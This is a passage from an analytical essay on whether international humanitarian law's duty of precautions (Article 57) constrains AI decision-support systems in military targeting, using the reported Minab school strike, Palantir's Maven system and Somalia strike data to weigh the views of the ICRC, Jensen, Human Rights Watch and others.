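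The US has not formally accepted responsibility. In May, however, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, conceded that the Pentagon's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile. A general from outside CENTCOM conducted the inquiry. According to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, members of Congress have said that the general submitted a first version of the findings in April and that CENTCOM then held on to it. In July, lawmakers publicly called for the findings to be released (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

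The fullest account of the inquiry's findings is a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, based on people involved in the inquiry. Kalinin (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий* ("A failure of intelligence and technology"), summarises it for the Ukrainian outlet Focus. US military intelligence had classified the school site as an IRGC facility for many years, although satellite images had shown new walls and entrances separating the school from the military compound for almost a decade. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system that was not connected to planners' main target database, which nobody updated.

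### What Maven did

The Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, is the software at the centre of the Iran campaign. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme of the 2010s that used AI to help analysts search drone video. In Iran it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in March that Maven also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and proposed how to attack, including which munitions to use. Anthropic's language model, Claude, is one part of Maven, according to Defense One (2026), though early reports referred to a "Claude-based system".

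According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg's sources said that the school site was among those Maven recommended for attack on the first day, and that some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. In Kalinin's summary, these staff expected the system to notice outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike.

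The original error was therefore human and predated the war. Planners working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials had blamed humans as early as March, and in October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a person had made the final decision. Both views are consistent with Bloomberg's account, because trusting software too much is also a human failing. For Article 57, the useful question is which check would have caught the error and whether someone could practicably have carried out that check.

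Better image recognition would probably not have been enough to prevent the Minab strike. Pentagon data from 2024, cited by Livingstone (2026) in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, show that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures matter for vehicles and weapons seen from a drone, but the reported problem in Minab was a wrong label on a fixed building. A system could recognise the building perfectly and still repeat the wrong label.

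Checking other records could have exposed the error. The American military already had the 2019 note and the satellite images, and the building was openly in use as a school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare target lists automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send any anomalies to a human. This precaution would take little effort, and AI is well suited to it. But Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. He adds that AI which merely copies existing military tasks can speed up the errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

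### Was there time to check?

O'Connor reports that the campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or roughly one every 86 seconds, and 13,000 within a month. Bloomberg's sources said that Maven had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

However, the rate of strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target. The United States and Israel chose when to start the war, and the building in Minab was a fixed target that had been in a database for years, unlike the targets that appeared suddenly in Iraq in 2003. Planners could have reviewed it weeks earlier, so lack of time is a weak excuse.

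Staffing may have been the tighter limit. According to Kalinin, the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm reduction teams by about 90%, and CENTCOM's team had gone from ten people to one. None of them examined the school site before the strike. If checking each of 1,000 targets took 20 minutes, the work would take about 333 hours, which is a little over four eight-hour days for ten people and about 42 for one. A state cannot easily argue that a check was impracticable for lack of staff if it had recently dismissed the people who would have made it.

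Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, and concluded that the strike pointed to a failure to take feasible precautions. The UN mission went further and found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed a war crime. According to an Associated Press report in Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or damage from a strike next door. The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

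Accounts differ on which crime the mission meant. The UN statement quoted by the Associated Press refers to indiscriminate attacks, whereas EconoTimes quotes a finding of making a civilian object the object of attack. The difference matters because criminal liability depends partly on what the attackers knew, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that they believed the school was a military building. A breach of the duty to verify is easier to establish, because it requires only that those responsible failed to take a practicable step that would have shown the building was a school, even if nobody meant to hit one. If Bloomberg's account is accurate, there is a strong case that the United States breached its customary duty to verify.

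Because the US struck thousands of targets, it can partly defend itself by citing the ICTY committee's remark that a few failures do not make a system of precautions inadequate. But nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether Minab was a rare failure, because that depends on how many other database entries were out of date.

### Somalia before and after Maven

A single disaster cannot show whether AI makes civilian deaths more or less common overall. Airwars, a British organisation that records civilian harm, tried to approach that question with older data. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published jointly with The Intercept, examines alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Project Maven's image-recognition software arrived there in December 2017. The date comes from a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in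 Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the main figures:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose from about 0.39 to 0.52. At the earlier rate, the 153 strikes in the second period would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for some 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher death rate per strike accounts for the rest. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but only about nine strikes did so in the first period and just over 30 in the second, so the difference could easily be chance.

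Earlier in 2017 President Trump had also declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. That change alone could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike. The study has no comparison group, such as a similar campaign without Maven, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so some of the 153 may not have involved it. Shabibi reasonably finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm, but the figures are not evidence that it increased harm either.

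Looking only at deaths per strike would also be wrong, because Maven may have helped to increase the number of strikes by finding more things to attack. Shabibi describes a case from the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the right arm of a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that his friends had been driving him home from work. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that detection was not evidence that the people inside were fighters.

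## How much human judgement, time and preparation does the duty demand?

In both Gaza and Iran, people reportedly approved the strikes that software had helped propose. Lawyers disagree about what Article 57 required of those people before they approved a strike, and some deny that the law requires human judgement at all.

### Must a human make the legal assessment?

According to the ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, people must determine for themselves whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or carry out are lawful, including whether an object is a military objective. Software may do technical work that informs the decision. Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and the ICRC does not object if commanders treat the estimate as one source among others. But it objects to basing an attack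 solely on the output of an AI decision-support system, because the person approving the attack would be a "human rubber stamp". In its view, users must therefore check the output against all other information reasonably available.

Blanchard and Bruun similarly warn that if operators passively approve whatever an AI-DSS recommends, the system works in practice as an autonomous weapon, even though a human formally authorises each strike. They report broad agreement that commanders may rely on machines within limits, though nobody has settled what those limits are.

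Jensen (2020), an American law professor, makes the main argument against the ICRC's view in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't say that a human must perform it. In his view, the law should require the best possible application of its rules, not merely the best that humans can manage. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of applying the law but should not be "an end in itself". Jensen is writing about autonomous weapons, but if he is right about those, the law can hardly require more human judgement for an AI-DSS, which leaves the final decision to a person.

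The phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" plainly refers to people. Jensen accepts this, but reads it as settling who is responsible. Commanders who send an autonomous weapon into battle would have to answer for what it does, as would the people who developed, reviewed and approved it. He borrows an example of a routine attack from legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target hidden by bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, and does no legal analysis.

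The example is not enough to support Jensen's argument, because a targeting cell that included a lawyer had already reviewed the target. It shows that people may divide the work of judging a target, which the ICRC would not dispute. If Lavender worked as the Israeli officers described, nobody properly established whether the target was a fighter, which is part of that work.

Jensen and the ICRC would disagree about how far a commander could rely on a system that had proved better than people. Suppose tests found that one in 200 people on a software-generated list was a civilian, compared with one in 20 when analysts worked alone. On Jensen's reasoning, a commander could approve the list without judging each name again, provided the software had completed the analysis that Article 57 prescribes. The ICRC would still want a human to assess each attack. Under both views, the commander would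 have to make any further check that was easy to do.

Jensen's argument is weaker for proportionality. He quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who points out that a system needs precisely labelled examples to learn the proportionality rule. The law's terms are vague, perhaps deliberately, to leave room for context and expert judgement. Jensen answers that states may not use a system that cannot apply the rule, and that a legal review of the weapon would establish whether it can. But the reviewers would also need precisely labelled examples to test the system.

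Jensen also wrote in 2020 that states had not accepted a requirement for human judgement. By August 2026, a draft text in the UN talks on autonomous weapons included such a requirement, with specific measures that the ICRC (2026) described as practical operational guidance. The draft is not binding and does not cover AI-DSS.

Both sides may idealise the human decision-maker. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Rosalie Greipl of the Geneva Academy argues that IHL experts tend to imagine someone rational, free of emotion and bias, and in control of the technology. Companies can easily claim that software meets that ideal better than any person. Greipl argues that developers build their assumptions into the software, which then influences its users, so a final check cannot correct everything. A system that analyses how people walk might mark a disabled civilian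 as a threat, and a reviewer with the same idea of what looks suspicious would miss the error. Greipl does not conclude from this that the law needs less human judgement.

### Can a force that chose a fast pace plead lack of time?

Armed forces want AI-DSS partly because they are fast. A force that acts sooner on its information may hit a missile launcher before it fires or moves, and that advantage counts in deciding which precautions are feasible. Speed can also help with precautions. Blanchard and Bruun note that when software filters intelligence, people do not have to review it all by hand and have more opportunity to think.

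Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN discussions that June, reports that British forces tested a prototype called ASGARD during a 2025 NATO exercise in Estonia and presented it as a way to shorten the targeting process from hours or days to minutes. Human Rights Watch accepts that feasibility depends on circumstances, but says that a party should not "manufacture the very time pressure that it then invokes" as an excuse. If a force chooses an AI-enabled method that leaves too little time for verification, it cannot use the lack of time to justify skipping verification.

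This argument is convincing where the enemy has imposed no deadline. But attackers always choose their pace to some extent, and a slower campaign may give the enemy time to disperse or strike back. A commander should be able to count that as a military disadvantage, as long as it applies to the target in question. A launcher may be gone in ten minutes, but a barracks will still be there tomorrow, so a general wish to keep up the tempo does not make it impracticable to check the barracks. No one has to attack a target quickly just because software proposed it quickly. The ICRC recommends "tactical patience", which may mean slowing down at certain points to allow time for deliberation.

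*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon aims to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If one person spent 20 minutes reviewing each target, about 333 people would be needed at any one time, and a force that could not spare them could not attack as many targets.

Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that if most commanders approve targets in a hurry, a hurried review may come to look reasonable, because the law judges attackers by what a reasonable commander would do. They defend the "friction" in slower procedures because people use that time to verify information and question it.

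A court could reply that a common practice may still be unreasonable. But the test from the Galić case sets no minimum time for a review, so judges would probably look to military practice. The danger is greater for states outside AP I, because their own practice helps form the custom that binds them. In its 2024 report on challenges to IHL, the ICRC warned that some states treat precautions more as a policy option than as a legal obligation. A state that describes its careful checks as voluntary can abandon them without admitting a breach.

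### When does the duty begin, and whom does it reach?

Constant care applies to military operations and not only to attacks, so it is the most natural source of duties that arise before anyone plans a particular strike. One likely duty is keeping target databases up to date. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former target analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency who appeared in a Sky documentary about the Minab strike. He said that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that records went years without review and leaders considered this acceptable. He also said that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey say that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless, which would make it worse than an honest mistake.

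An internal deadline is evidence that the organisation thought the work practicable, though it is not law. Once the war began, an overdue record was a reason to verify the target again, so the Pentagon would gain little by objecting that much of the neglect happened in peacetime, before the rules on attacks applied. If the Pentagon could not review every record at once, it could have attacked targets with current records first.

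Human Rights Watch argues that attackers cannot take proper precautions unless they can foresee how a system will perform, and that armed forces are using the battlefield as a testing ground. The ICRC wants developers to test an AI decision-support system against enemy deception and realistic civilian behaviour, study how users respond to it, and retest it if its purpose changes. It also warns that when several systems contribute to one decision, an error in one can spread through the whole process. If a system proves unreliable, the force should be able to suspend it until it is fixed and retested.

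Even the ICRC does not present all its recommendations as existing law. It says that developers and armed forces "should" take most of these steps, and uses "must" for a shorter list that includes preserving human judgement, checking outputs against other sources and conducting legal reviews.

The legal reviews come from Article 36 of AP I, which obliges states to examine whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful to use. The ICRC says an AI-DSS needs a review if it is part of a weapon system or of how a force expects to use one. Blanchard and Bruun find it less clear that Article 36 covers this software. Whether a review is required matters in practice because, before buying a system, a state is in a good position to demand error rates from the supplier and decline to buy if they are too high.

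In August 2025, SIPRI researchers Bruun and Bo argued that reducing bias may be a legal duty as well as good practice. By bias they mean systematic, unfair errors that affect particular groups. If a system treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy membership, it will wrongly flag migrant workers in places where many of them use such cards. Software can also miss people. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* gives the example of estimating how many civilians are present from phone activity. If a third of residents have no phone, a count of 20 phone users means that about 30 people are there. War can make such errors worse, for instance because data collected before the fighting represent the population less accurately as more people become disabled.

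Bruun and Bo write that taking constant care to spare the civilian population arguably means taking account of all its members, including differences in age, sex, ethnicity and disability. This reading is plausible, but they acknowledge that states and experts have yet to work out which measures it would require. Collecting better data may also put the local population under more surveillance.

Companies do much of this work, and they often continue it after delivering the product. SIPRI's *The military AI industry's involvement in armed conflict* (October 2026) says many AI systems are likely to need constant monitoring and updates from suppliers while they are in use. Armed forces that don't fully understand a system may also depend on the supplier's advice.

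Jensen would count people in research and production among those responsible under Article 57. That stretches the words "plan or decide upon an attack". An engineer who trained a model years earlier did not decide on any attack, though one who adjusts the threshold for listing targets during a campaign comes closer to doing so. In either case, the armed force still has its own duty. Palantir may be right that it was not responsible for the source data used in Iran, but then the Pentagon remains responsible for that data.

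The ICRC regards technology companies and their employees as civilian in principle, but their infrastructure can meet the definition of a military objective if a warring party uses it. In 2026 Iran struck Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, which also provided many civilian services. Even if a data centre is a lawful target, the attacker must take the same precautions for the civilians who depend on it.

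### Could the duty require using AI?

If an AI-DSS demonstrably made fewer mistakes than analysts working alone, Quéguiner's reasoning about precision weapons and Schmitt's about verification would both support using it. Jensen finds further support in Article 57(3), the duty to choose the objective whose attack endangers civilians least. Software could compare many possible targets, and an uncrewed aircraft could watch a site for longer before anyone had to decide. The ICRC asks states to consider designing AI-DSS specifically to protect civilians, for example by tracking where they are or recognising protective emblems, but it does not assert a duty to use AI.

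The ICRC is also wary of the promises made for new technology. In *We cannot let AI be deployed on the battlefield without oversight*, a statement to the UN Security Council, the ICRC's chief legal officer, Cordula Droege, recalls that promoters advertised chemical weapons as more benign than artillery in the First World War, and blinding lasers as less lethal than bullets in the 1980s. She adds that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have not brought better outcomes for civilians. These examples are a good reason to distrust advertising, but a weaker reason to dismiss a measured improvement in a particular system, because many things besides technology determine how destructive a war is.

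Woodcock and Dorsey object to asking whether AI outperforms humans, because humans and software produce the results together. To measure the software's effect, a force would have to compare its whole procedure with and without it, and look at more than the error rate. Suppose analysts alone propose 100 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and with an AI-DSS they propose 1,000, of which 40 are wrong. The error rate has fallen from 10% to 4%, but four times as many mistaken attacks could follow. The duty to verify applies to each attack and so favours the more accurate procedure. Constant care applies to the operation as a whole, so the total number of mistaken attacks matters too, and the force could adopt the more accurate procedure without attacking ten times as many targets.

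The case for an obligation to use software is strongest when the software only flags possible mistakes in targets people have already chosen, such as the automatic check against public maps that some targeting experts want. A false alarm takes up time and occasionally means a real target is missed, but it doesn't add a civilian to the target list. The main risk is that people stop checking for themselves when the software flags nothing.

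### Better practice, new rules or a halt?

The ICRC starts from existing law and supports new legal instruments or guidance where necessary. Armed forces could adopt most of its recommendations now, without a treaty, but outsiders can seldom see whether they have done so. Human Rights Watch therefore wants states to disclose immediately how they use AI when applying force.

For international policy, Blanchard and Bruun compare three routes:

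| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI-DSS to the talks on autonomous weapons | Builds on a decade of debate about humans and machines in targeting | Those talks have mostly avoided focusing on AI itself, and AI-DSS have far more uses |
| Set up a dedicated process | Can deal with those wider uses and with human rights | Takes time and money, and may produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons |
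| Take no specific approach | Keeps discussion flexible | Likely to produce general principles without detailed safeguards |

They recommend that states consider whether they need a dedicated process, but say the substance could justify any of the three. There is a real risk of conflicting rules. For instance, the Patriot missile system could come under one set of rules in manual mode and another in "auto-fire" mode.

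Campaigners want more immediate action. In March 2026 Article 36, a British organisation, called for a halt to AI target recommendations. Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, want a moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions" until states have met several conditions. These include reliable and lawfully collected data, explainable systems, and a speed and scale of operations that human users can manage.

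A moratorium would have ruled out the reported use of Lavender, but it would not have corrected the outdated record of the school in Minab. Its effect would depend on the meaning of "basis". A ban on AI that proposes targets would still allow software that checks them, but a ban on all AI in targeting would remove that possible safeguard. The states that use these systems would also have to agree to stop, and Human Rights Watch itself observes that many of them treat military AI as a strategic imperative. Its briefing cites a January 2026 Pentagon strategy on "accelerating" American dominance in the field.

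The UN discussions of 2026 had not come close to such a halt. The exchanges on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June were informal and were not treaty negotiations. The talks on autonomous weapons were further along. The ICRC (2026) urged states to use that year's review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to launch negotiations on a new protocol. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed their joint appeal for bans and restrictions on autonomous weapons on 25 August. Their original appeal, in 2023, had asked for such rules by 2026 (Al-Monitor, 2026). Government experts met again from 31 August to 4 September, and Stop Killer Robots addressed them on the draft's paragraphs about human control.

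A protocol limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender or Maven as long as a person formally approved each strike. The ICRC does address connections between the two kinds of system, recommending that an AI-DSS never send target recommendations directly to a weapon that attacks people without further human intervention.
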